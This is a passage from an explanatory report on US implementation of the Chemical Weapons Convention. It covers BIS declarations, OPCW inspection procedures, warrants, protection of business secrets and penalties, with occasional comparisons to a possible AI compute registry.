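Growth within a range does not appear on the form. If the company had gone from 150 to 190 tons, it would have had nothing to add, and once it is above 200 tons, it could almost triple its output, from 350 to 990 tons, without changing the range it reports.

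If a site has more than one plant, the company adds up only the output of plants that each made more than 30 tons of the chemical. A site with plants producing 190 and 25 tons therefore has a total of 190 and is exempt from inspection, while a site with plants producing 175 and 40 tons has a total of 215 and is subject to it, although both made the same amount. Read literally, the rule would let a site make 100 tons in four plants of 25 tons each and declare nothing, though a chemical company would rarely find that worth the expense. The UDOC rule avoids the problem by adding up the whole site's output. A compute registry would have to choose between the same two methods for a cluster of AI chips spread over several buildings.

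### Corrections, reviews and returned filings

Under the Regulations, a company has 15 days to amend its declaration after a change that affects what inspectors would find, such as a new chemical, a different production range or an additional plant. It has 30 days for changes to names, contacts and ownership, and 45 days if BIS asks for a correction after an inspection. It can leave typing errors until its next filing.

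Special rules apply when a plant is sold, because a midyear sale could otherwise split a declarable quantity into two amounts that are each too small to declare. For example, the old owner of a phosphorus trichloride plant might make 20 tons before the sale and the new owner 25 tons after it, so that neither passes the 30-ton threshold. If they choose to file separately, both must still submit declarations for their part of the year, and BIS combines them. The site keeps the identification number BIS gave it, so its history stays in one file.

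BIS also periodically asks companies about their production, use and trade of covered chemicals, and it can question companies that have never filed. Companies have 30 working days to reply. They need not create new records, only answer from those the Regulations already require them to keep. These requests can catch a company that misread the thresholds, but they are much less effective against one that gives the same false figure twice, so inspections are the main test of whether the figures are true.

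When a company files a declaration it did not need to file, BIS returns it with a letter explaining why, and keeps a copy of the letter but not of the declaration. BIS does this to protect business information that the government had no right to demand. As a result, it does not build up production figures for companies just below the threshold, which are the most likely to cross it next.

### State or BIS?

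Neither the Regulations nor BIS's public guidance names the office that sends the annual U.S. declaration to the OPCW. The Regulations refer to the sender only as "the United States" or "the U.S. Government."

The regulations are more specific about smaller messages, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends. When a company amends its details, BIS forwards the amended declaration to the OPCW. When a plant making unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs) reports that its output has fallen, BIS informs the OPCW. If two successive owners of a Schedule 1 facility report their trade separately for parts of one year, BIS submits both reports. By January 2009, BIS was describing direct dealings with the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, and with other OPCW members.

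State's role as National Authority suggests otherwise. BIS also could not compile a full declaration alone, because some government sites fall outside the Regulations. Someone has to combine the figures for those sites with the industry data, and State is the department with authority over the whole declaration.

BIS probably prepares the industry part of the annual declaration and sends routine corrections itself, while the declaration goes out in State's name. Which agency's staff transmit it may matter little to a company, which deals with BIS either way. The OPCW receives messages about American plants from BIS, which is not the National Authority, apparently without difficulty.

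### The December form for UDOC plants

The OPCW chooses UDOC sites to inspect from the latest data it has, and for the first three months of each year that data is more than a year old. A site that made 260 tons in 2025 is open to routine inspection in 2026. If it makes only 140 tons in 2026, it should no longer be open to inspection, but the OPCW will not know that until the United States sends its 2026 figures in March 2027. Inspectors could arrive in February 2027 at a plant that had fallen below the threshold or even closed.

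BIS added the "Change in Inspection Status" form in March 2007 to deal with this. A company may use it if its site is currently subject to inspection and its output for the year will stay below 200 tons through the end of December. BIS then tells the OPCW that the site is not subject to inspection in the coming year.

For 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for the form by 14 December and invites companies that shut down during the year to send it too. The regulation gives 15 December, and BIS does not explain the difference, so the earlier date is safer. Filing is voluntary, but a company that does not file remains subject to inspection for at least the first 90 days of 2027.

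A site whose output drops below 200 tons may still have to file a declaration if it made more than 30 tons of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Such a site can send its full declaration for 2026 in December, two and a half months early, and skip the form. If a late order pushes output over 200 tons, the company must explain why in its filing.

The form fixes a weakness of any register with annual updates, but it relies on the company's estimate, made two weeks before the year ends. BIS sends that estimate to the OPCW before anyone has checked the final figure.

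### How many file, and what it costs them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), published on 7 March, gives the best recent figures for the size of the system. It estimates 725 respondents, 10 minutes to 12 hours for each response, and 15,815 hours a year in total. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires agencies to estimate the burden of their forms and invite comments before the White House budget office renews its approval.

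That comes to just under 22 hours per respondent, and in total to the work of about eight full-time employees. Since no single response takes more than 12 hours, the average respondent must submit at least two a year, which fits the February and September filings. The notice lists the annual cost to the public as zero, which presumably excludes the wages of the chemists and lawyers who work those 15,815 hours.

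These figures are estimates, and BIS did not prepare the notice with great care. It lists only the Schedule 1 forms, although its description covers every category, and it gives two versions of the approval number. A second notice on 16 May allowed another 30 days for comments and kept the same figures, according to PRIA's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance* (2025), a summary on a website that tracks federal rules.

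The summary calls the 725 respondents businesses, but the notice does not say whether a company with three plant sites counts once or three times, or separate declared sites from trading companies that only report exports and imports. It therefore cannot show how many American sites are on the OPCW's register today. The closest figures are Commerce's from May 2000, which add up to an estimated 559 sites. The 725 respondents of 2025 could include about as many sites plus the traders, or fewer sites if the industry has consolidated.

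Even by the higher figure, the program is small. A few hundred companies each spend about three working days a year on it on average. Most presumably spend less, since a UDOC site whose output has not changed can confirm last year's filing in a few minutes.

### Who files on time

The United States submitted its first declaration almost three years late, but it now meets its deadlines with little time to spare. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025) lists it among the members that declared their 2024 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2025. Its data on Schedule 1 facilities arrived on 17 March and the rest on 28 March. The year before, the last American data arrived one day before the deadline. The United States was on time again in 2026. Its forecasts for that year reached the OPCW on 30 September and 29 October 2025, two and three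 days early respectively.

For 2024, 90 members had activities to declare, and 21 of them missed the deadline. Ten of the 21 filed before the end of April 2025, including Belgium, Iraq and Latvia, which were one day late. Indonesia filed in August, Turkmenistan in November, and Kuwait on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Another 11 members formally declared that they had nothing to report, and the remaining 92 had sent nothing by the end of March 2026. Many of those 92 probably have no chemical industry that they need to declare, but the lack of a filing does not prove it.

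Slightly fewer members filed on time in 2026. By 31 March, 66 had declared their activities for 2025 and another six had reported that they had none, compared with 69 and seven a year earlier. Colombia, Georgia and Iran had filed on time in 2025 but did not in 2026. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had warned the OPCW that they expected difficulties, in line with its rules.

Members meet the deadline more often for forecasts than for declarations of past activities. Of the 37 that declared expected Schedule 2 or 3 activity for 2026, only Belgium and Türkiye missed the deadline of 1 November 2025, by four and three days respectively. The 37 are mostly countries with larger chemical industries and established offices, whereas those declaring past activities include many that report only a little trade.

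The OPCW records when each national declaration arrives, and the US declaration has been on time in each of the last three years. This is fair evidence that the US collection system works, but it does not show that the declarations are complete, because a declaration can arrive on time and still omit a plant that BIS has never heard of.

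## How an OPCW inspection of an American plant is hosted

OPCW inspectors arrive at a plant with a copy of its declaration and compare it with what they find. A government host team led by BIS escorts them for the whole visit, and the team leader decides whether each request to see an area, a building or a record is reasonable. The inspectors write a report of what they found, without giving a pass or a fail, and BIS follows up with the company on any problems.

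BIS sets the rules in Part 716 of the Regulations, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. Its *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* explains them to companies and advises them on how to prepare.

### From the OPCW's notice to the inspectors' arrival

Suppose the OPCW decides to inspect the phosphorus trichloride plant described earlier, which raised its output to 350 tons a year in January 2027. The OPCW's staff choose Schedule 3 and UDOC sites at random, usually by computer. They weight the draw to spread inspections fairly across regions and to reflect what they know about each site. The company therefore can't predict when it will be inspected.

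For a Schedule 3 site, the OPCW must notify the State Department at least 120 hours (five days) before its inspectors reach the plant. State then sends written notice to the plant's owner and operator, normally within six hours. The notice gives the type of inspection, the reason the OPCW chose the site, the starting time and the inspectors' names.

BIS sends its own notice to the contact named in the company's declaration, asking whether the company consents to the inspection and whether it wants help preparing. The company has four hours after receiving the notice to consent. If it wants help, BIS sends an advance team at no charge. The team normally arrives a day or two after the OPCW's notice and goes through the briefing, the records and the tour route with the plant's staff. A company that bought the plant recently must tell BIS if the seller kept the old records, so that BIS can ask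 the seller for them.

Schedule 2 sites have less time, because the OPCW has to give only 48 hours' notice. If State takes six hours to notify the plant and the plant takes another four to refuse consent, BIS has about 38 hours left to get a warrant.

The Convention also lets the United States object to individual inspectors. Under the Act, the President must give great weight to a reasonable belief that an inspector has been involved in terrorism, has done something that would be a felony in the United States, or would put national security or the economy at risk. No court can review the objection.

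### Consent and warrants

The government must ask for consent before any inspection, and the U.S. Code lets a plant refuse "for any reason or no reason". A company that consents agrees to open any area, item or record that the inspectors need for their task, and to let them interview staff. The main exception is technology covered by the State Department's arms export rules, which nobody may show to the inspectors without the government's permission.

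If the company does not consent to an inspection, BIS asks a federal judge for an administrative warrant. The company normally does not take part in the proceedings, and the government does not have to suspect it of anything. BIS must submit an affidavit showing, among other things, that the Convention is in force for the United States, that the plant must file declarations and is subject to routine inspection, and that the inspection will not exceed the Convention's time limits.

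For the phosphorus trichloride plant, the affidavit would also have to show that the OPCW chose the site at random, that the site had not had more than one routine inspection that year, and that the visit would not push the national total for Schedule 3 and UDOC sites above 20. If the affidavit covers everything required, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. The warrant specifies the areas and documents to be searched, the earliest start and latest finish, and the inspectors' names if the government knows them.

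A company that refuses consent is therefore unlikely to stop a routine inspection, but a judge will check that the OPCW has kept to its own rules. Without that review, a company that thought the OPCW had inspected it too often would have to rely on BIS to object.

The Act also makes it unlawful to willfully refuse entry or delay an authorized inspection, and a company that does so can be fined. Since the Act expressly allows a company to withhold consent, the offense presumably begins when the company keeps the inspectors out despite a warrant.

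Section 102 of the Act also bars the government from making anyone waive a constitutional right for the Convention's purposes as a condition of a federal contract or any other federal benefit. Without this ban, an agency could require its contractors to consent to inspections in advance, and a chemical company that sold to the military would lose its right to insist on a warrant. AI companies sell to the government too, so unless a law on inspecting data centers included the same ban, agencies could demand consent through contracts.

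### Briefing, tour and records

The host team includes BIS staff and the FBI agent the Act requires, though Congress lifted that requirement in 2000 for plants that destroy chemical weapons. According to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the program's first five years, the team typically had six to eight people from Commerce and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, plus the FBI agent. The Defense agency, part of the Defense Department, had experience escorting foreign inspectors. BIS planned to take over its role by the end of 2006 and reduce the team by one or two people.

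On Monday morning the plant's staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours. They must cover safety rules, the site's layout, the boundaries of the declared area, the production process, any scheduled chemicals on site and any changes to the declaration. The briefing does not count toward the time limit, so if it ends at noon, the 24 hours allowed for a Schedule 3 inspection run until noon on Tuesday. The host team leader can agree to more time after consulting the plant.

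After the briefing the inspectors usually go on a "windshield tour", a drive or walk around the whole declared site, which BIS encourages but the Regulations don't require. The inspectors then look more closely at the declared plant, including where raw materials arrive, the pipes and reactors, the control equipment and the waste area. They can also photograph equipment and interview staff. If the host team leader agrees, they may look at other parts of the site to clear up an ambiguity.

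The records check depends on the site's category. For Schedule 3 and UDOC sites, BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* says that spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports should be enough, because the declaration gives only a range. The plant must provide its records going back to the start of the previous calendar year. In this case, the inspectors would check that output in 2026 was between 30 and 200 tons, as the company declared.

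Inspections of Schedule 2 sites are much stricter, because inspectors must also check that nobody has diverted the chemical to another use. They ask for a "material balance" covering the previous three years and the current year to date, in which opening stock plus production should equal shipments plus closing stock. A plant that started the year with 5 tons of thiodiglycol, made 40 and shipped 38 should have 7 tons left. If its tanks hold only 6, the staff have to explain the missing ton, for example as waste or as residue in drums. The inspectors then pick some batch records and check them against the annual totals.

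BIS's guide also gives an incorrect formula for plants that consume a Schedule 2 chemical. It sets the opening stock plus the amount consumed equal to the amount consumed plus the closing stock, which is true only if the opening and closing stocks are equal. The first "amount consumed" should presumably be the amount the plant received.

### Samples and the final report

A plant must normally provide a chemical sample if the inspectors ask for one. The owner or manager decides whether the plant's own staff, an inspector or someone else present takes it. The laboratory may test the sample only for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless the parties agree otherwise after consulting the plant, and the sample may not leave the United States for analysis.

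By February 2006 the OPCW had taken samples during industry inspections only twice, both times at the inspected country's request and never in the United States. The OPCW's staff expected sampling to become more common at Schedule 2 sites, and BIS had arranged for chemists from the Defense and Energy Departments to help its host teams. By 2025 sampling had extended beyond Schedule 2 sites, and inspectors took samples that year at one of the British UDOC plants mentioned earlier.

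The inspectors write up their preliminary findings and go through them with the host team and the plant's staff. This meeting must finish within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, or by noon on Wednesday in the example. If the plant's staff find a mistake, they tell the host team, which raises it with the inspectors. The leaders of the two teams then sign two copies of the findings, and the plant receives a duplicate of the host team's copy.

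The OPCW sends its final report to the State Department about two weeks after the inspectors return. BIS forwards it to the company, which has at least seven working days to comment, and considers the comments in its own reply. BIS also writes to the company about anything the company still has to do, such as correcting its declaration.

### Time limits, facility agreements and costs

The notice periods and limits below were in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Notification, duration and frequency of inspections*. The last row comes from the neighboring section of the Regulations.

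| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | UDOCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice to the State Department | 72 hours before inspectors enter the country for a first inspection, 24 hours for a routine one | 48 hours before they reach the site | 120 hours before they reach the site | 120 hours before they reach the site |
| Maximum duration | No limit for a first inspection; the facility agreement sets the length of later ones | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
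| Maximum number a year | The OPCW decides according to risk | Two per site | Two per site, and 20 nationwide together with UDOC sites | Two per site, and 20 nationwide together with Schedule 3 sites |
| Facility agreement | Always | Unless the plant and the OPCW agree that it is unnecessary | If the plant asks for one | If the plant asks for one |

The limits are reflected in how many inspector days, a measure that counts each inspector separately, the OPCW spends at each kind of site. According to OPCW (2025), its 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024 took 2,223 inspector days. The average was about 21 for a Schedule 1 facility, 18 for a Schedule 2 site, 10 for a Schedule 3 site and 8 for the "other chemical production facilities", which correspond to the American UDOC sites and accounted for 137 of the 200 inspections.

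A facility agreement is a contract between the US government and the OPCW on how inspections of one site will run. The host team and the inspectors normally draft it during an inspection, and the State Department concludes it in coordination with BIS, which must approve the final text. The company is not a party to it, but it can help BIS prepare for the negotiations, observe them as far as the Convention allows, and comment on the final version. The company can still refuse consent to any later inspection. For a Schedule 1 facility, the agreement sets the frequency and expected length of routine inspections, which the Convention does not specify.

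The company pays its own costs, such as staff time, legal advice and lost production, and reports the total to BIS within 90 days of the inspection. The reported average was about $24,000 by 2006. BIS said this was 55 percent less than it had expected in 1999, which implies an original estimate of about $53,000. BIS credited good preparation for part of the difference, which is plausible, but the figures come from the companies and don't show how much the cost varied.

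### Challenge inspections

Inspectors check a plant's declaration in a routine inspection and investigate another country's accusation in a challenge inspection. Before seeking a challenge inspection, a member country can request an explanation. If the request concerns a company subject to the Regulations, BIS can demand the relevant information, and the company has five working days to provide it.

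The accusing country decides whether to seek a challenge inspection. Under Part 717 of the Regulations, BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the OPCW must notify the State Department at least 12 hours before its inspectors reach the American point of entry. State decides when to tell the owner, and its notice must include the evidence or reasons the accusing country gave. BIS hosts the inspectors at private sites, as it does for routine inspections, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours.

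The company again has four hours to consent. If it refuses, the Justice Department, with help from BIS, must seek a criminal search warrant, which a judge can grant only on probable cause, meaning enough evidence to believe that someone has broken the Act. The accusing country's evidence may not meet that standard, so a company can probably block a challenge inspection in some cases where it could not block a routine one, even though the suspicion against it is greater.

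The Convention partly allows for this. Its rules on challenge inspections require a country to give the greatest degree of access, but let it take account of its constitutional limits on searches. For the United States, these include the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches.

The FBI has a larger role in a challenge inspection than in a routine one. An agent accompanies the inspectors in both, but an accusation of making chemical weapons also concerns a possible federal crime, which the FBI would investigate. The same visit could therefore serve as both a treaty inspection and part of a criminal inquiry. BIS would host the inspectors, and the Justice Department would seek the warrant.

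### The President's power to refuse

Under section 307 of the Act, the President can deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if the President determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The section is one sentence long and does not mention evidence, a deadline or court review. The debate has been about challenge inspections, but the section's wording covers routine ones too.

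A refusal would breach the Convention, as Levy argued, and could also do lasting damage abroad. If the American President can refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, other governments can claim the same right, and one that was hiding chemical weapons would have a strong reason to call the site secret. Challenge inspections are the Convention's main way of reaching undeclared sites, so this exception would most help the governments that the inspections are meant to catch.

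Defenders of the President's power to refuse inspections can point out that a challenge inspection could reach a nuclear weapons plant or an intelligence site, and that a hostile government might request one to spy. The Convention's own protection against such abuse is hard to use, because 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council must vote to stop an inspection, and they have only 12 hours to do so. The Act also requires any refusal to be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, which should rule out using the power to protect an illegal program.

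This is a good argument for protecting secrets, but the Convention already lets a government do that without refusing the inspection. During a challenge inspection, the host country can cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and limit the areas or samples that inspectors see, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the accusation another way. A President would need to refuse outright only if the inspectors' presence at a site were itself dangerous. Section 307 is not limited to such cases, so the objection seems stronger than the reply.

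The OPCW received no request for a challenge inspection in 2024, and no member appears to have requested one since the Convention took effect, so nobody knows how an American President would respond to a request.

### What the first inspections showed

By February 2006 BIS had hosted 67 industry inspections. Almost all of those in 2000 were first visits to Schedule 2 sites. Once inspectors had visited all of these sites, they turned to other categories, and 70 percent of the inspections in 2005 were at Schedule 3 sites. BIS said it had fully demonstrated compliance at every site, but this is its own assessment, and the OPCW's reports on individual plants are not public.

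By the time of the hundredth inspection in 2008, BIS had also made 84 visits to help companies prepare. Inspections had averaged about one a month since May 2000, according to BIS (2008).

This appears to be the latest total that BIS has publicized. Extrapolating at the same pace gives around 300 inspections by 2026, but the pandemic must have reduced the number. The government has an exact figure, because the President must include it in an annual report to Congress.

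The 2006 review also gives a better idea of the register's size than the 2000 figures. More than 640 American plant sites had to file declarations, and 97 percent of them were open to inspection. At 12 inspections a year, the average site would wait about 50 years for a visit. Inspectors visit some categories much more often than others, and most UDOC sites could reasonably expect never to be inspected. Because inspectors will check only a small share of declarations, the system relies on each company knowing that it might be chosen.

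According to the same review, BIS had submitted about 7,400 declarations and amendments to the OPCW's staff since 2000. BIS therefore seems to send the industry part of the American declarations itself, although State is the National Authority.

In the first 18 months, the host teams and the inspectors disagreed several times about how much of a site the inspectors could see. The solutions included the windshield tour and clearer guidance on site boundaries. Boundaries remain the first topic in BIS's guide to lessons from inspections. Several companies may share one chemical complex, and the declared site is the part under a single operator's control, whose boundary may not follow the fence or the property line. The guide advises companies to give the declared area its own name, so that inspectors don't expect to see the whole complex, and to have official documents ready to support the boundary.

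Ordinary safety measures can also raise suspicion. Inspectors at every type of site except declared Schedule 1 facilities look for signs that the site is making warfare agents. The guide's list of such signs includes armed guards, guard dogs, emergency shelters, decontamination equipment and enclosed control rooms. Many American plants have some of these for good reasons, and some are required by law, so BIS advises staff to explain them during the tour.

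Records cause more routine problems. Inspectors often want paper copies of data that the company keeps only on computers, and may ask for proof of who owns the site or evidence that the declared product codes are right. More seriously, the review found that headquarters staff at some companies had declared sales figures when the Regulations require the amount produced, processed or consumed, and the companies had to correct their filings. A compute registry could have the same problem if a company's head office reported the chips it had bought, while inspectors counted the ones installed in the building.

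## How business secrets are protected

OPCW inspectors who complete a material balance at a Schedule 2 plant learn how much it makes, ships and loses, information a foreign competitor would want. Several parts of the Act address this risk by setting out what the government may collect, whom it may tell and who pays if a secret gets out.

### Why companies accepted inspectors

American chemical companies had hosted trial inspections, so they knew roughly what a real one would involve. They also had a commercial reason to want the United States in the treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) explains that American companies, like those in other member countries, may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members. Since April 2000 the Convention has applied the same ban to Schedule 2 chemicals. If the United States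 had stayed out, an American maker of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, would have lost its customers in every member country.

Companies took on paperwork and a risk to their trade secrets. Congress kept the paperwork down partly by limiting what the government may ask for. Under the U.S. Code's *Reports required by United States National Authority*, companies report only the "minimum amount of information and data necessary" for the OPCW. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* exempts weak mixtures from reports and routine inspections. The Act's limit for Schedule 2 chemicals is 10 percent, but BIS sets a more generous 30 percent cut-off for most of them. Another section exempts UDOCs that form by accident and leave with the waste.

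### What counts as a secret

Section 103 of the Act defines confidential business information as trade secrets, or commercial or financial information that is privileged and confidential. Examples in the U.S. Code include any chemical structure, plant design or operating method, any sale or shipment of a chemical, and any input or result that reveals the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses or makes.

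The definition also includes eight kinds of data that inspectors may not examine unless the Convention requires it: financial, sales and marketing, pricing, personnel, research and patent data; files kept for environmental or workplace safety rules; and records of people and vehicles entering or leaving. The bar on sales data does not cover shipment data, because inspectors need it to do a material balance.

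The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has decided which fields on its forms ask for confidential information. *Confidential Business Information*, Part 718 of the Regulations, identifies those fields.

| Filing | What BIS treats as confidential automatically |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 declarations and reports | Everything except the certification form and Form 1-1 |
| Schedule 2 declarations and reports | One question on Form 2-2, and everything on the later forms |
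| Schedule 3 declarations and reports | Forms 3-3 and 3-4 |
| UDOC declarations | Nothing |
| Attachments to any filing | Only the technical descriptions that new Schedule 1 facilities send |

A company that wants to protect anything else must identify it in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would harm its competitive position. This requirement most affects UDOC sites, the largest group on the register. The Act's definition covers any result that reveals a quantity produced, so a UDOC company would have a good argument for keeping its output private, but it has to make that argument itself. A compute registry would need similar decisions about each field, because a data center's address is rarely secret but its chip count often is.

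The Act does not protect the advance notices that companies send before they import or export a Schedule 1 chemical. To keep export notices confidential, BIS relies on the secrecy provisions of the export control rules and on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. Only those general exemptions protect import notices.

During an inspection, the plant's staff must tell the host team which information is confidential so that the team can have it marked. Staff may cover or remove confidential material that the host team considers irrelevant to the inspection. An unmarked document could go to The Hague with too little protection, so companies have good reason to list their confidential information in advance.

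### Who may see it, and what happens to officials who leak

Section 404 bars the government from releasing confidential business information in response to a freedom-of-information request. Federal law already had an exemption for trade secrets, but that one leaves more to argue about in each case. The U.S. Code then lists those who may receive the information anyway:

- The OPCW and other member countries can receive it, under the Convention's rules on confidentiality.
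- A congressional committee with jurisdiction can receive it if its chairman or its senior minority member asks in writing.
- Other federal agencies can receive it to enforce the Act "or any other law", and the government can use it in legal proceedings, with as much secrecy as the case allows.

The last of these is broader than it appears. Congress kept the Environmental Protection Agency out of inspections, but nothing in section 404 bars the agency from receiving declarations for its own enforcement cases. Read literally, the Act even requires the government to share them for that purpose.

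The OPCW grades confidential information as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". US policy is to mark all facility information in declarations as "protected", and whatever inspectors see on site as "protected" or "highly protected". The OPCW may still pass some declared information to other members that ask for it, and they must store it at the same grade. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, inspectors' contracts forbid them to reveal confidential information while they work for the OPCW and for five years afterwards. Five years is short for a production process that a company might use for decades.

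The Act's own penalty has no such time limit. A current or former federal official who willfully discloses protected information, knowing that the law forbids it, faces up to five years in prison, a fine and forfeiture of property. Section 404 also applies to the OPCW's staff, but they have immunity from national courts unless the organization's Director-General waives it.

Under Condition 16 of the Senate's ratification resolution, the President must tell Congress within 30 days of receiving persuasive information that an OPCW employee has willfully leaked an American company's secrets and caused it a loss. The President then has 270 days to certify that the Director-General has waived the employee's immunity. Otherwise, the United States withholds half of its yearly dues until the OPCW waives immunity or the matter is settled to the company's satisfaction. In 1997 the Senate capped those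 dues at $25 million a year, with later adjustments for inflation, so the United States could originally have withheld up to $12.5 million a year. This gives the OPCW a strong reason to waive a leaker's immunity, though it could also punish the whole organization for one employee's act.

### Disclosure in the national interest

The State Department, in coordination with the interagency group, can disclose company secrets in the national interest. This power covers any information that companies have to report, including whole categories of it. The Act does not define "national interest", and the limits on the power are mostly procedural.

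State must normally notify the company, and the government may not release the information for 30 days afterwards. If the company objects, the agency seeking disclosure must review its objections and give it a hearing. State must then tell the company the outcome at least ten days before the planned release. On the shortest timetable, a company therefore has about 20 days to object, attend a hearing and receive a decision. Part 718 adds that State decides case by case, and describes the power as a response to freedom-of-information requests, which is narrower than the Act's wording.

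The State Department can skip the notice if giving it would conflict with national security or law enforcement needs. A company could then learn of the disclosure only afterwards, when a hearing would be useless. Section 404 does not provide for court review of the decision, although other federal laws may allow it.

### If a secret gets out

If an inspector who visited the phosphorus trichloride plant in 2027 passes details of its process to a foreign rival, which starts using the process in 2029, Section 103 allows the American company to claim compensation from the United States. The company can do so even though the inspector did not work for the US government, because the Act treats anything done under the Convention as done by the United States for a public purpose. The loss therefore falls under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes.

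After giving State the year's notice described earlier, the claimant sues in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears suits for money against the government, or in a federal district court if the claim is for $10,000 or less. The government cannot invoke sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue a government without its consent.

In court, the company needs only a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if nobody rebuts it, that someone from the OPCW revealed or took its information without authorization. The court considers the information's value and availability, whether patents or trade secrets protected it, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The rival's launch in 2029 would therefore count as evidence. The government then has to disprove the company's case, which is a heavy burden because it must show that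 an employee of an international organization did not leak something. Congress probably put this burden on the government because the company has even less chance of finding out what happened at the OPCW.

The clause on evidence mentions only OPCW staff, although companies can also claim for takings by American officials. Read literally, it would require a company whose secrets a Commerce employee had leaked to show that the OPCW leaked them. The company could avoid this problem by suing for damages in a district court, which the U.S. Code allows for wrongs by either group.

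The company can also sue the foreign rival in an American court. If a court has held the United States liable, the government must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign person or firm that knowingly helped or induced the leak. Those sanctioned lose access to American arms, controlled exports and bank loans, and the President must block their assets to recover what the government paid. Apart from the blocked assets, these measures would matter little to a salaried inspector, but they could ruin a foreign chemical firm. The State Department must also refuse visas to the leaker, to anyone who trades in the stolen secrets, and to their spouses and minor children.

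A foreign government that knowingly helped faces at least five years without American arms sales, loans from American banks or most foreign aid. The President can waive sanctions on a country to protect national security, but the Act has no such waiver for individuals and firms. The President may suspend sanctions on either if the offender pays full compensation.

For an American company, the most useful of these remedies is the claim against its own government, because the company does not have to find the leaker or collect money abroad. The sanctions mainly protect the Treasury and deter future leaks, and they come late because the one-year notice and a lawsuit have to come first.

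### Samples

A chemical sample can reveal more than a document, because impurities and traces of catalyst can show a chemist how the plant made the product. Part 103 of the State Department's regulations therefore sets out several stages for requesting samples. The host team leader tells the plant's staff about the inspectors' request, which should be in writing. The plant can volunteer a sample or say why it should not have to provide one. If it does not volunteer one, the host team leader notifies it in writing that the sample is compulsory.

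Only Commerce can refer a private plant's dispute to State, so the company has to persuade Commerce first. The grounds listed in the eCFR include dangers to safety and national security, conflict with the Convention's confidentiality rules, and unnecessary disruption to the plant. If the plant has a facility agreement, inspectors must use the sampling points named in it. Otherwise, they must give due consideration to the points the plant already uses. Refusing a compulsory sample can count as obstructing the inspection.

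In a challenge inspection, the host team can also negotiate over where and how inspectors take samples and whether the samples leave the site. With consent or a search warrant, inspectors may take air, soil, wipe or wastewater samples in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter.

The ban on analyzing samples abroad began as one of the Senate's conditions (Condition 18), and Congress repeated it in the Act. It protects companies well, since American courts could do little if a foreign laboratory's staff leaked their secrets. But the OPCW certifies laboratories so that samples can be analyzed independently. If every country adopted the American rule, a government under suspicion could insist that its own laboratories examine the evidence. Having inspectors analyze samples on site would partly solve this, if their equipment were good enough.

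### The yearly test of harm

The Senate also required, in Condition 9, that the President certify to Congress before ratification and every 1 January afterwards that the Convention's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming the legitimate activities of chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. In July 2004 George W. Bush delegated this task to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also writes the declaration rules.

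The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects evidence through public comments. It asked about effects during 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021) and has published similar notices for each of the next three years. In the notice for 2024, BIS requests both figures and a description of any harm. The notice also covers "intermediates", chemicals that form and disappear within a manufacturing process, so a drug maker can be affected without selling or storing a Schedule 1 chemical. A firm that includes business secrets in its comments must also file a public version without the secrets.

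The comment period for 2024 ran from 9 December 2024 to 8 January 2025. A certification that considered every comment would have missed the Senate's 1 January deadline by at least a week.

The notice for 2024 does not report how many comments earlier rounds drew or what the latest certification found. The yearly reports of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) add little. The *BIS Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* had a section on the Convention, but the main text of the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 has none and does not mention the certification. Anyone can count the public comments for 2024 in the online docket, BIS-2024-0054.

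Clinton (1997) certified in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting a Certification Required by the Ratification Resolution*, on 31 December 1997, that firms were "not being significantly harmed", the same words he had used before ratification. The December letter is a single sentence in the Senate's own phrasing and gives no evidence. It also came more than two years before any American company had to file a declaration, so it can't show how the Regulations affected firms.

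Even a careful certification would be narrow, because Condition 9 concerns only Schedule 1 and most declared plants handle nothing on that list. It would not cover a Schedule 2 manufacturer that lost a secret during an inspection, or a UDOC site that found the forms a burden. The condition also sets no consequence if the Secretary of Commerce cannot certify, whereas a leak under Condition 16 can cost the OPCW half of its American dues. A law on compute reporting could copy the yearly test, but it would need to cover the harms and burdens that most reporting companies face and publish the results.

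## How late, missing and refused filings are penalized

Under the Act, BIS investigates, drafts the charges, negotiates with the company and argues the case, but the company owes a civil penalty only after the Secretary of State has signed the order or let a judge's decision stand. By contrast, BIS itself fines companies that break its export control rules.

The Act creates this split. Under section 501, reprinted in Justia's *Sec. 6761* (2020), the Secretary of State must notify the company before imposing a penalty and can change the judge's decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719* sets out Commerce's procedure, and the eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* sets out State's. Once a case begins, the State Department is the government party, but Commerce's lawyers represent it.

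### Willful violations and honest mistakes

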